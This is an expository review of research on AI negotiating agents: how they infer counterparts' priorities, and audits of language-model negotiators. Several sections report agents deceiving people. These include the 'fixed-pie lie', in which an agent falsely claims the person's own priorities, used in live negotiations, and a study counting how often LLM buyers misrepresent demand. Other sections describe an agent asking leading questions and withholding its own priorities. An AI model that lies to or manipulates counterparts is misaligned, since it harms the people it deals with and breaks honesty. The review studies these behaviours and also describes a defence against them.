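The paper reports 75 participants, but its test statistics fit groups of 26, 26 and 27, or 79 in all. With those group sizes, 23 people accepted the offer after the lie, compared with 15 in each of the other groups. Both differences are statistically significant (p = .027 and p = .014). The evidence on fairness is less certain, because Gratch and colleagues seem to have used a test meant for two ratings from the same people, but each participant saw only one version. The differences in satisfaction could be due to chance, and trust hardly varied.

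The results show that people judge a deal partly by what they think the other side is getting, so an agent's disclosures are useful to it even when they give the person no accurate information. The results don't show that honest agents do badly in general. The honest opponent in the study revealed that both sides could gain from trading, then made an offer that kept most of the gain for itself. An honest agent would have little reason to make that offer, and people might have readily accepted a more equal one.

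The result for the silent opponent supports the idea that people expect something in return for their answers. But the silence also left participants to guess what the opponent wanted. Those with a fixed-pie bias should have guessed that it wanted the same fruit they did, and found its offer as fair as people who heard the lie did. Far fewer people accepted the offer from the silent opponent than from the lying one, so either the bias was weaker than Gratch and colleagues assume or the one-sided questioning put people off.

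Participants also only imagined the negotiation. They had nothing at stake, couldn't ask the opponent anything and could only accept or reject the offer. Nazari, Lucas and Gratch (2017), in *Fixed-pie Lie in Action*, therefore had agents use the lie against people in live negotiations on IAGO. The lying agent won more points and still seemed fair and honest. In a second study, they made the agents push for more. These agents gained a lot in the short term but left people dissatisfied, which would matter to any agent that had to negotiate with the same people again. LyingAgent used the same lie in the first human-agent league.

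People also tell this lie in unscripted conversation. In *Predictive Models of Malicious Behavior in Human Negotiations* (2016), Nazari and Gratch compared the misrepresentation game with a large collection of face-to-face negotiations and found that the game described how dishonest negotiators won while seeming fair. They also found that deceptive negotiators gave signals that a program could use to detect them.

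An agent needs to bargain well to profit from what it learns. The agents in the simulation calculated their offers by formula, but agents built on language models aren't guaranteed to bargain well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave such agents information about the other side's preferences. The agents modelled those preferences accurately and early, but didn't reliably get better results. They often gave the other side what it valued without getting something they valued in return, and the final deals depended heavily on the opening offers.

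### Proposing the reverse deal

Professional rules offer limited protection against this kind of lie. Gratch and colleagues point out that the American Bar Association forbids lawyers to knowingly misrepresent facts, but doesn't count statements about price or value in a negotiation as facts. Some scholars consider such lies unethical anyway because they harm the other party. Others object to false words but not to false displays of emotion, so by their standard an agent could look disappointed at losing an item it doesn't want.

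A person who suspects a fixed-pie lie can test it by proposing the same deal with the roles reversed. In the first fruit example, the man can offer to take the apples and leave the woman the oranges. If she liked all fruit equally, as she claimed, she would have no reason to object. But she has no use for oranges, so she must either accept a worthless share or go back on what she said.

The test costs the person little or nothing, because the lie consists of claiming the person's own priorities. If a deal looks equal under those priorities, the two shares must also be worth the same to the person. In the spice game, where whole units make the split slightly uneven, swapping shares would cost the person 2 points:

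| | Person's points | Agent's points, as claimed | Agent's true points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's proposal | 26 | 24 | 41 |
| Reverse deal | 24 | 26 | 9 |

If the agent's claims are true, it should welcome the swap. If it refuses, the person learns that it probably wants gold and iron more than it admitted, and can propose the honest trade that gives both sides 35 points. The agent might have other reasons to refuse that it hasn't mentioned, such as needing all of one item, so a refusal doesn't prove that it lied. A lying agent could also accept the swap if it expects no better offer, because 9 points is more than its fallback of 4.

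The misrepresentation game leaves out this defence because the agent makes only one offer and the person can't reply with another. It also assumes that the person tells the truth. If the person in the three-fruit example falsely claimed to like pears best, bananas second and apples least, the copying agent would end up stating its own true priorities. Without splitting any fruit, it could then get at most 3 points, perhaps by keeping the pear and giving the person the apple and banana, which are really worth 5 points to them.

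Other lies fall outside the model too. An agent could exaggerate its fallback, or claim to need all three apples to earn a bonus, which an additive formula can't represent. It could also appeal to another idea of fairness, such as that whoever needs the goods more should get more. Nishi and Fukuta's *A Preliminary Implementation of Simulator for Misrepresentation Game with Ambiguous Preferences* relaxes a different assumption by letting the parties' preferences be ambiguous.

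For a company that uses such an agent, the greatest practical risk probably comes from using it with many customers. The agent claims to have the same priorities as each customer, so the fixed-pie lie changes from one customer to the next. Gratch and colleagues point out that customers who compared notes could discover that the company had told them different things.

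## Campsite negotiations: reading priorities from free conversation

A person who clicks "I like gold more than iron" on a menu has ranked two issues. An agent that negotiates in ordinary conversation has to learn from typed remarks like "We like to have bigger fires," which suggests that firewood matters to the person but doesn't compare it with anything. Much of the research on how an agent could do this uses a collection of chats about camping supplies.

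### Nine packages to divide

For *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) collected 1,030 conversations between people playing neighbours at a campsite. Each pair had to divide three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood, and neither player knew what the other wanted. The researchers gave each player a random priority order. Each package earned a player 5 points if it was their top priority, 4 if it was their second and 3 if it was their third. If either player walked away, both got 5 points.

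In one of the conversations, the two players had these issue weights:

| | First camper | Second camper |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 4 | 5 |
| Water | 5 | 3 |
| Firewood | 3 | 4 |

An even split would give each camper 18 points, for a joint value of 36. The highest joint value is 42, which they would reach if the first camper took all the water and the second took everything else. They agreed that the first camper would take three packages of water and one of food (19 points) and the second would take the rest (22 points), which put their joint value one point below the maximum.

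Joint value can't exceed 42 points for any pair of priority orders, so trading by priority can raise it by at most a sixth, compared with two fifths in the spice game. Misjudging the other side's priorities therefore reduces joint value fairly little in this task, whereas failing to agree lowers it to 10 points.

In DealOrNoDeal, an earlier collection of negotiations, people divided books, hats and balls. Those chats consist mostly of offers, since the players had no reason to want a hat except its points. People dividing camping supplies could talk about why they needed them. Before chatting, the campsite players also thought up reasons for their priorities, such as a long hike, and watched a video advising them to discuss preferences and start with high offers. People without this preparation would probably reveal less.

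### Requests that mislead

The second camper wants food most, but begins by asking for "some firewood to start off with". An agent that takes this to mean firewood is the top priority will immediately rule out the camper's true order. In the next message, the camper calls water "a little important", although it is their lowest priority, and suggests taking more food instead.

The proportional rule that Konishi and colleagues use is less strict, but applying it to these messages would reveal nothing about the camper's priorities either. The camper has now asked for each of the three items once, so multiplying the items' shares of the total weight gives 5/12 × 4/12 × 3/12 under every possible order, and all six orders remain equally likely.

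The camper's next proposal is more useful: "You can have all the water if we can have all the food?" This suggests that food matters more to them than water, which leaves three possible orders of priority. But the final deal is misleading again. Because the other camper insisted on some food, this camper gets all the firewood and only two packages of food, as if firewood mattered most to them.

People also state needs indirectly, as when someone mentions going on runs to explain why they want water. They talk about their children's needs as well as their own, and they make small talk. Three researchers labelled 4,615 messages from 396 of the chats. People argued that they needed an item themselves in 964 messages, but said that they didn't need one in only 196. They asked what the other person wanted in only 377 messages, about one per chat, even though the video had recommended discussing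 preferences.

Remarks like "We have plenty of water to spare" are especially useful to an agent because they show what the person might give up, but they are hard for a program to recognise. The best program Chawla and colleagues trained scored 46 out of 100 at finding such remarks and 82 at finding questions about preferences, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

The two people in a chat tended to use similar tactics. This correlation can't show who influenced whom, but an agent that argues competitively may well get competitive arguments back, and a person arguing that way is less likely to say plainly that they have water to spare.

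### Counting statements and offers

In 2015, Zahra Nazari, Gale Lucas and Jonathan Gratch adapted a method from negotiations between programs to use both statements and offers from people. Johnson and Gratch later built this counting method into their salary agent. The method averages a score based on what people say about an issue with the ratio of what they claim to what they leave.

In Nazari and colleagues' study of negotiations between people, averaging the two kinds of evidence gave the most accurate estimates, but the formula is crude. For the final campsite deal, the ratio gives the second camper a weight of 2/1 = 2 for food and 0/3 = 0 for water. For firewood it would require dividing 3 by 0, so a program needs a special rule for when someone claims all of an item. The count and the ratio also have different scales, so whichever produces larger numbers has more influence on the average.

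The method also needs plenty of evidence. In Nazari and colleagues' study, people exchanged an average of 5.8 offers and 9.9 preference statements. When Johnson and colleagues applied the method to negotiations on IAGO, where people averaged 3.7 offers and 2.1 statements, it often couldn't determine which of two issues mattered more to a person. In free conversation, somebody also has to label each remark as positive or negative before the program can count it.

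### Information that people get but don't use

A negotiator can misjudge the other side's preferences because the other side revealed too little or because the negotiator overlooked what it did reveal. Johnson and colleagues tried to separate these failures in 477 menu-based negotiations on IAGO. Each participant negotiated with one of four agents and then ranked the agent's priorities. The researchers ran the counting method on the record of each negotiation to estimate what an attentive person could have learned. If both the participant and the method got the priorities wrong, the participant had probably failed to draw out enough information, but if only the participant got them wrong, the participant had failed to use the information available.

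In the campsite conversation, the first camper never asks whether food or firewood matters more to the second, and so fails to draw out useful information. The second camper does use what they have heard from the first, reminding them that they don't care much about large fires and asking for all the firewood.

Participants who ranked the agent's priorities more accurately reached deals with higher joint value (a correlation of .45) and scored more points themselves (.30). Johnson and colleagues divided participants into thirds by accuracy. The top third were about as accurate as the counting method and the other two thirds were much less accurate, so many people had missed available information. Part of this gap was inevitable because the researchers grouped people by the same accuracy they then compared.

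Johnson and colleagues also conclude that the top third were better at drawing out information. The tests they report don't establish this, because each one compares people with the counting method within a single third. To establish it, they would have to show that the method learned more from the top third's negotiations than from those of the other two thirds.

An agent's assumptions about the person also affected how much its offers revealed. Two agents assumed from the start that the person's priorities complemented their own. One of them, which opened with a strong demand, claimed everything it valued most and offered what it valued least, so its priorities were easy to infer. Agents that assumed the person wanted the same things split the issues evenly, and their offers revealed little.

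### Predicting priorities before the chat ends

An agent can't wait for researchers to label a conversation that is still going on. Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, trained a program to predict a person's priority order directly from an unfinished chat:

1. A language model called RoBERTa converts each message into numbers, with a tag to show who wrote it.
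2. A second network combines each message with the ones before it, so the program can make a new estimate as the chat goes on.
3. The program gives food, water and firewood a score between 0 and 1 and ranks them by score.

During training, the program receives a penalty for each pair of items:

$$\text{penalty} = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.3 - (s_{\text{preferred}} - s_{\text{other}})\bigr)$$

Here the two *s* terms are the scores of the item the person really prefers and of the other item. Suppose someone prefers food to firewood. Scores of 0.7 for food and 0.6 for firewood are in the right order, but they are so close that they still bring a penalty of 0.2. Reversing the scores would raise the penalty to 0.4. An order with one pair reversed therefore usually gets a smaller penalty than one that is completely backwards, which helps the program improve gradually.

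The researchers used each campsite chat twice, once from each player's side, giving 1,548 training examples in each round of testing. They added the reasons that players had written down beforehand, since these connect phrases about hikes or bonfires to known priorities. To give the program extra practice with offers, they also added 4,074 examples from DealOrNoDeal, replacing "book" with "food", "hat" with "water" and "ball" with "firewood".

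After five messages from the person, the results were:

| Method | Whole order correct | Top priority correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16% | 32% |
| Word frequencies | 28% | 53% |
| Trained on DealOrNoDeal only | 45% | 68% |
| Trained on campsite chats only | 60% | 82% |
| Trained on campsite chats and both additions | 64% | 83% |

Five messages is late in the negotiation, because the average chat has fewer than twelve messages from both sides combined. Chawla and colleagues also calculated a weighted average of the program's accuracy after each of the first five messages, with the early ones counting more. By this measure, the program got the whole order right 49 per cent of the time and the top priority right 70 per cent of the time. An agent using the program would have to base its first offers on a rather unreliable estimate.

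One of the researchers, an expert on negotiation, tried the same task on 100 chats and got 75 per cent of the priority orders right after five messages, compared with 66 per cent for the program. Some of the program's mistakes came from long messages, indirect answers, and people who gave up something they wanted out of sympathy. But the expert also got a quarter of the orders wrong, which suggests that the messages often don't contain enough evidence. Some people spend their early messages on small talk, and others discuss only their top priority.

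The program was most accurate when its estimate was least useful. It got 69 per cent of priority orders right when the two players had the same priorities, and so had nothing to gain by trading, but only 60 per cent when they had the most to gain. Chawla and colleagues suggest that people state their preferences and make offers more often when they are competing for the same items. There may also be a simpler reason. The program reads both players' messages, and if it confuses one player's preferences with the other's, the mistake doesn't affect its answer when both want the same thing.

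This program only reads a conversation, so it can do nothing about missing evidence. An agent that takes part can ask.

### An agent that asks first

*ASTRA* describes an agent for the campsite game that tries to learn the other side's priorities before making an offer. The agent is built on the language model GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. In a sample negotiation, it values food at 5, water at 4 and firewood at 3, and its partner, another language model, has the reverse priorities. The agent asks for the partner's highest priority and learns that it is firewood. It then asks whether food is the partner's lowest priority, and the partner says yes, which gives the agent the full order because there are only three items.

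The second question steers the person toward "yes", which suits the agent best because food is the agent's own top priority. The agent could learn the same thing by asking for a neutral comparison, such as "Which matters more to you, food or water?"

The agent also takes more information than it gives. The partner asks twice about the agent's priorities and gets no answer. The agent demands all the food, all the water and one package of firewood, a split worth 30 points to itself and 10 to the partner. The partner, a language model, keeps negotiating politely, but a person might be less patient. In Gratch and colleagues' fruit experiment, only 56 per cent of participants accepted a lopsided offer from an opponent who had disclosed nothing.

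### When the answer is unclear

If the partner's answer is unclear, the agent assumes that the partner's priorities are the opposite of its own, much as the IAGO agents fill gaps in their own favour. Only one of the six possible orders fits this assumption exactly. Suppose the partner, like the agent, values food most and firewood least, and the agent offers them one package of water and three of firewood. The agent estimates that the offer gives the partner 4 + 15 = 19 points, not far below its own 23, but the partner actually gets only 4 + 9 = 13.

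A wrong assumption also changes how the agent interprets the person's later offers. The agent classifies a partner as generous if their latest offer asks for fewer points than their previous one, and as greedy if it asks for more. Suppose the same person gives up a package of food and asks for one of firewood instead. They have conceded 2 points, but the agent calculates that they have gained 2, so it classifies them as greedy and bargains harder.

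The agent can catch some of these mistakes by looking for statements that contradict its estimate, and for offers that would give the person fewer points, by that estimate, than the agent's own last offer. If the person turns down the water and firewood (19 points by the estimate) and asks for two packages of food, one of water and one of firewood (15 points), something in the estimate must be wrong, so the agent works out the priorities again from what the person has said and offered.

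Sometimes, though, the estimate is correct. In another sample negotiation, the partner had said that it wanted firewood most and food least. It then turned down an offer worth 19 points to it and proposed one worth 17. The agent asked about the partner's priorities again, although the partner had simply made a poor proposal. A person who likes to have some of everything could trigger the same response. The agent won't ask again if a person lies about their priorities and makes offers that match the lie.

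### From an estimate to an offer

The agent passes its estimate to a linear-programming solver, a standard tool for finding the highest value of a weighted sum within set limits. The solver looks for the division of packages that achieves

$$\max\; S_{\text{agent}} + (1-\lambda)\,S_{\text{partner}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad S_{\text{agent}} \le S_{\max}$$

The two *S* terms are the sides' scores, and the language model chooses λ and the cap on the agent's own score. The agent counts the partner's points equally with its own when λ is 0 and ignores them when λ is 1. On average, the agent set λ to about 0.9 for partners it classified as greedy and 0.3 for those it classified as generous.

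In the sample negotiation, a package of firewood is worth 3 points to the agent and 5 to the partner. With λ at 0.3, giving it to the partner adds 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to the sum and keeping it adds 3, so the solver gives it away. With λ at 0.5, giving it away adds only 2.5, so the solver keeps it if the cap allows. An error in either λ or the estimated weights can therefore change the offer.

To allow for errors, the agent runs the solver with several values of λ and the cap to produce a shortlist of offers. The language model then rates each offer by how likely the partner is to accept it and how well it fits one of nine bargaining tactics. This step can lead the agent to choose an offer that is worse for both sides. At one point in the sample negotiation, the shortlist included an offer worth 27 points to the agent and 15 to the partner, but the agent chose one worth 26 and 14, mainly because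 the language model rated it a better fit for the chosen tactic.

The end of the same negotiation shows how a correct estimate can help. The partner proposed a deal worth 22 points to the agent and 18 to itself. The agent asked to trade one of its firewood packages for one of the partner's water packages, which gained each side a point, and the partner accepted.

### What the optimiser added

*ASTRA* compares the full agent with a version that makes offers without the optimiser (the solver and the steps around it). Each version negotiated 100 times with GPT-4o as its partner.

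| | With optimiser | Without optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's points in agreed deals | 24.31 | 20.75 |
| Partner's points in agreed deals | 14.50 | 16.83 |
| Negotiations ending in a walk-away | 16% | 4% |
| Agent's points in all negotiations | 21.22 | 20.12 |
| Partner's points in all negotiations | 12.98 | 16.36 |
| Joint value in all negotiations | 34.20 | 36.48 |

The optimiser earned the agent 3.56 more points in negotiations that ended in a deal, but only 1.10 more across all negotiations, including walk-aways. Counting only deals overstates how well a tough agent does, because it leaves out the negotiations in which toughness led to no deal. Across all negotiations, the partner lost more than the agent gained, and average joint value was lower than an even split would give.

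The agent walks away if its partner makes no concessions for three turns in a row, or twice offers it less than its fallback despite a warning. Against a partner instructed to be fair, the agent walked away from 35 per cent of negotiations and averaged 18.16 points overall, about what it would get from an even split. Against a greedy partner, it walked away from 85 per cent and averaged 7.9 points.

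The comparison doesn't isolate the value of asking, because the two versions differ in how they choose offers. Measuring that value would require a version that never asks and instead assumes opposite preferences, and perhaps another that knows the partner's true priorities from the start. The scores also don't measure how often the agent's estimates were right, which audits of language models test more directly.

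The agent negotiated only with simulated partners in these tests, not with people. Six experts rated its messages as more strategic than its partner's (2.91 versus 1.98 on a four-point scale), but they judged single messages from those simulated chats, and an expert may approve of a demand that would make a real counterpart leave.

### Letting the language model read and a formula keep count

Konishi and colleagues, in their April 2026 paper, divide the work differently. They use a language model, GPT-4.1, only to interpret each message, and Bayes' rule to keep track of the evidence. The language model identifies what the message is about, which can be a single issue, one option within an issue, or a comparison between two of either, and whether the speaker favours or opposes it. The program then updates the probability of each possible set of preferences *h*:

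$$P(h \mid d, z) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(z \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here *d* is the latest offer, and *z* is what the language model extracted from the message. One unclear remark shifts the probabilities only slightly, so the program doesn't need a default like the one in *ASTRA*.

Multiplying the two probabilities treats the offer and the message as independent evidence, which they often aren't. Suppose a camper asks for all the firewood and adds, "We really need firewood." If the offer and the remark each make it twice as likely that firewood comes first, the formula makes it four times as likely, although the camper has made one point in two ways. The formula would also count a bluff twice.

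The researchers also tested a simpler method, in which the language model estimates the other parties' scores directly. The table compares the methods in a simulated six-party dispute over a sports facility. The agreement rates are for runs in which every party used the same method, and the error is the average squared difference between the leading party's estimates and the true scores.

| Method | All six agreed | At least five agreed | Error |
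|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit estimate | 37% | 76% | – |
| Language model estimates scores directly | 32% | 69% | 163 |
| Bayes' rule with offers only | 56% | 92% | 189 |
| Bayes' rule with offers and statements | 62% | 89% | 159 |

Adding statements made full agreement more common but slightly reduced the share of runs in which at least five parties, including the two with a veto, agreed.

More surprisingly, the direct estimates led to fewer agreements than keeping no explicit estimate, even though they were almost as accurate as the best method and more accurate than Bayes' rule with offers only. Konishi and colleagues point out that their own method's errors were more evenly spread across the parties, which matters when a single unhappy party can prevent full agreement. However, the difference in spread is small. Another possible explanation is that a language model's direct estimates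 change from round to round without new evidence, while Bayes' rule carries the earlier evidence forward. Measuring the error in every round would help test this.

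## Two audits of language-model negotiators

A negotiating agent built on a language model can get a poor deal because it misreads the other side, or because it bargains badly despite an accurate reading. The deal alone usually doesn't show which happened. Two audits from 2026 studied these problems separately. In one, agents had to work out each other's priorities from the conversation. In the other, researchers gave agents a ranked list of the other side's preferences and examined how they used it.

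### Negotiations with a known answer

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 40 negotiations about job offers and supply contracts for *Mind or Message?*. Each negotiation has five issues with five possible levels, and each side has a private table of weights that add up to 100. The researchers know both tables, so they can check what an agent believes about its partner and calculate the value of each of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals.

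Every negotiation covers five issues. The sides weight two of them differently and can trade one for the other. They want opposite outcomes on the third, and neither cares much about the fourth. The fifth is a common-value issue, on which both sides want the same outcome.

The researchers ran each negotiation four times, for 160 runs in all. They varied which of two model families played which side, and whether the agents were told to describe their priorities truthfully or were allowed to misrepresent them. The agents agreed on a deal in 96.2 per cent of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. The table compares their deals with deals picked at random from all those that both sides would accept.

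| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Joint value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best level chosen on the common-value issue | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents lost slightly less joint value than expected by chance, but did no better than chance on the other two measures. They missed the best level on the common-value issue in 76.6 per cent of deals, although neither side would have lost anything by choosing it. Many of the people Thompson and Hastie studied made the same mistake.

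Deception doesn't explain much of the loss. Agents permitted to misrepresent their priorities lost 21.6 per cent of the joint value, compared with 19.5 per cent for those told to be truthful, and this difference could be due to chance. However, the difference may be small partly because few agents used that permission.

### One transcript, two payoff tables

Li and colleagues then froze the transcripts and asked a language model to identify the partner's priorities from each one. They used nine versions of the task from each side's position in all 160 transcripts, for a total of 2,880 questions, or "probes". Reading as the negotiator, the model correctly named the partner's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. Its estimate of the lowest score the partner would accept was off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100.

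The model's confidence was almost the same whether it was right (0.54) or wrong (0.52). An agent with this weakness couldn't tell when it needed to ask another question.

To test for projection, the researchers changed only the reader's own interests:

1. They told the model that it was an outside analyst with a stake of its own in deals of this kind.
2. They gave it the transcript and a private payoff table that matched the partner's true weights, and asked for the partner's priorities.
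3. They repeated the question with the same transcript and an inverse payoff table.

The researchers used an analyst because, if they had changed the negotiator's own table, its earlier offers would no longer have made sense, and the model might have reacted to that mismatch.

The model named the right top priority 66.6 per cent of the time with the matching table and 51.6 per cent with the inverse one, although a reader relying only on the transcript would give the same answer with either table. With 320 readings in each version, the swap must have turned at least 48 correct answers into wrong ones. Accuracy fell by between 13.8 and 17.5 points for every combination of model family and side, so the effect didn't depend on which models had written the transcript.

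With its ordinary table, the analyst was right 53.8 per cent of the time. A matching table raised accuracy by about 13 points, while an inverse one lowered it by only 2. This is probably because the two sides in these negotiations always have different top priorities, so a reader who projects is already at a disadvantage with the ordinary table. If so, projection accounts for some of the errors behind the 51.2 per cent figure.

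An agent that projects its own preferences onto its partner seems most accurate when the two have similar preferences, which is also when they have the least to gain from trading. The program that Chawla and colleagues trained on the campsite chats showed a similar pattern. Li and colleagues recommend that tests report accuracy separately for partners with similar and opposed preferences.

Projection can also lead to fixed-pie bias, in which an agent thinks its partner wants the opposite outcome on every issue and will therefore overlook the common-value issue.

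The partner's tone and stated seniority mattered less than the model's own payoffs. When the researchers reworded the partner's messages but kept the offers the same, the model identified the partner's top priority 52.5 per cent of the time from assertive messages and 47.2 per cent from accommodating ones. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not change this figure, although the model estimated that a senior partner would hold out for about one point more.

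The model also had to report what the partner believed about its priorities. Its answer matched the partner's reported belief 72.5 per cent of the time, even though those beliefs were right only 51.2 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that agents keep track of the conversation better than they understand the preferences behind it. But a single model answered the questions for both sides, so the answers may have matched because it read the same transcript the same way twice.

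Using one reader also limits the other results, because its mistakes may differ from those the negotiating agents made. Li and colleagues name neither the reader nor the two model families that negotiated, so their figures can't show whether newer models project less.

### Preferences supplied in advance

In the other audit, Cosentino and colleagues had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including the price, the model, the interior, the warranty and the trade-in value of the buyer's old car. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1-671B.

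Some agents received a list of the other side's preferences, sorted into "critical", "important" and "flexible". Their prompt also included instructions to exploit this list by demanding something in return for whatever the other side considered critical and pushing hard for things the other side cared little about.

The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement. In the Qwen3 results, a score of 0 is the point at which a party would walk away, and 1 is its ideal deal.

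| Who received the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. The buyer's gain of 0.069 is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the seller is unlikely to have gained much. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

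These scores may overstate how good the outcomes were, because more negotiations failed when only the seller had the list. The averages may cover only completed deals, as they do in a later experiment in the same paper. If so, counting each failure as 0 changes the result for Qwen3. The buyer's average then hardly moves (from 0.57 to 0.56), while the seller's falls from 0.39 to 0.31.

The agents' private reasoning showed that they had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues used a language model to extract each agent's beliefs about the other side from this reasoning. By the middle of the negotiation, over 70 per cent of informed buyers' beliefs correctly identified one of the seller's five most important features and the direction of the seller's preference. Before any offers, one buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service but cared little about the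 trade-in, so the buyer could press for better terms on it.

### Measuring what a concession earns

The researchers used two measures to find out where the bargaining went wrong. The first adds up how far an agent's new offer moves towards what it thinks the other side wants:

$$c = \sum_f \max(0,\; d_f\,\Delta_f)$$

For each feature *f* that the agent mentions in its reasoning, *d* is +1 if it thinks the other side wants more of it and −1 if less, and Δ is the change in the agent's offer. The other measure is the agent's own gain, averaged over the *K* features that matter most to it:

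$$g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(\theta_k)\,\Delta_k$$

The sign of the weight *θ* shows whether the agent wants more or less of the feature.

Suppose a seller cares most about a high price and a low trade-in value. It lowers the price by $3,000, a tenth of the price's permitted range, because it thinks the buyer wants that, so its concession is *c* = 0.1. If it changes nothing else, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05. If it also lowers the trade-in value by $2,000, a fifth of that range, its own gain is (−0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.05, so it has received something for the lower price.

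When agents made concessions, their own gain was typically close to zero or negative. With Qwen3, that gain was lowest for whichever side alone had the list. The seller with a list seems to have used it mainly to please the buyer.

The gain measure is rough because it ignores how much more one feature matters than another. If price is worth twice as much to the seller as the trade-in, the two changes in the example cancel out, even though *g* is positive. The measure also doesn't count favours that the other side returns in a later turn.

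The final deals support the same conclusion without relying on this measure. When the two sides wanted different options for the model, interior, warranty or service, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price, and the average difference was less than $1,000. In 123 negotiations over sedans, the first price anyone proposed predicted the final price much better than either side's price weight did.

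The prompts may have made the agents more accommodating. Besides being advised to trade strategically, both sides were told that reaching a deal was important and that any deal above their walk-away point was better than none.

### Requiring agents to plan a trade

Cosentino and colleagues also tested whether a template would help. Before each offer, both agents had to name something to give up and something to demand, then combine them in the form "I'll give them this if they give me that."

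The template didn't make deals more efficient. Among informed Qwen3 agents, the average distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal was 0.053 without it and 0.058 with it. The share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 per cent, but this may be chance, since negotiations with neither a list nor a template failed 13 per cent of the time in one experiment and 5 per cent in the other, with the same setup.

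Two sensible plans can conflict. In one exchange, the buyer and seller each offered something in return for a concession on the same term, the trade-in value. The buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller then offered to include accessories, but only if the trade-in went back to $5,000.

The lists themselves did bring deals closer to efficiency, reducing the average distance from 0.084 to 0.053 when both sides had a list. So information about preferences can help two agents find a better deal without helping the agent that has the information get a larger share.

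The two audits test different abilities. The agents in the car sale could read the other side's preferences from a list, so their success at stating those preferences is little evidence that they could have inferred them from conversation. Li and colleagues tested that inference and found it weak. Johnson and colleagues made a similar distinction for people, who can fail to draw out information or fail to use what they have.

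An agent with both weaknesses might gain little from fixing only one. When Li and colleagues divided their negotiations by how accurately the model later read them, the more accurate half had lost 20.0 per cent of the joint value and the less accurate half 21.3 per cent. The more accurate half more often settled the common-value issue well (26.7 against 18.8 per cent). These are only correlations, and varying how much agents know beforehand would be a better test.

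### Newer models with exact information

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one game, two copies of the same model traded two kinds of goods. Depending on the condition, the agents knew nothing about each other's values, knew only which good the other preferred, or knew exactly how much the other valued each unit.

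An agent that knows the exact values can work out how much it can take. Suppose one agent has gold, which it values at 1 point a unit, and wants iron, which it values at 3. The other has iron, which it values at 2 points a unit, and wants gold, which it values at 5.

| Trade | Gold owner's gain | Iron owner's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gold for two iron | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| One gold for two iron | 5 | 1 | 6 |

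A gold owner that knows only that the other side prefers gold can't tell whether trading one gold for two iron would leave the other side worse off. If it knows the exact values, it can see that the other side would still gain a point and might accept. Erdogan and colleagues call such a proposal extractive when it follows a better offer, because it benefits the proposer but reduces the total.

The effect of exact values depended on the model. The table gives the share of the maximum possible gains that each pair achieved.

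| Model | Preferred good only | Exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Models that already found good trades from a ranking tended to lose joint value when they had exact figures. In games where the second speaker had more opportunity to exploit the first, exact figures raised GPT-6 Sol's extractive counteroffers from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second speaker gained 11.1 per cent of the maximum total, and the first lost 22.5 per cent.

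Some newer models can therefore use information to gain an advantage, which the agents in the car sale rarely did. The comparison isn't exact, because both sides had the figures in these trading games. When Erdogan and colleagues gave exact figures to only one side in a separate game about price, an informed agent that moved second could still end up with less than its uninformed opponent.

Exact values were more useful when there was more to trade. With ten kinds of goods, nine of the ten models gained more with exact values than with a ranking alone. A ranked list may therefore have helped less in the ten-term car sale than exact weights would have.

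Yale University has also compared five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, examining which came out ahead and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), reported on 5 December. The announcement did not name the models or the winner.

### What model buyers reveal

The audits do not establish how often agents tell the truth when they choose what to disclose. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies this in a simulated supply chain. A buyer knows whether demand for a product is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the seller considers the two equally likely. They negotiate the order size and the payment. A buyer with high demand can get the seller to ask for less by pretending demand is low.

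The full study covers 9,840 negotiations between models. The figures on disclosure come mainly from 2,160 in which each of nine models negotiated with itself. The nine models, listed from weakest tier to flagship for each company, were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2; Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Gemini-3-Pro; and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Max.

Another language model classified each of the buyer's messages by what it revealed about demand. The figures are the shares of the buyer's messages in each class, averaged across negotiations.

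| What the buyer did | High demand | Low demand |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed its demand truthfully, directly or indirectly | 48.2% | 52.1% |
| Withheld it | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Posed as the other type | 4.0% | 1.4% |

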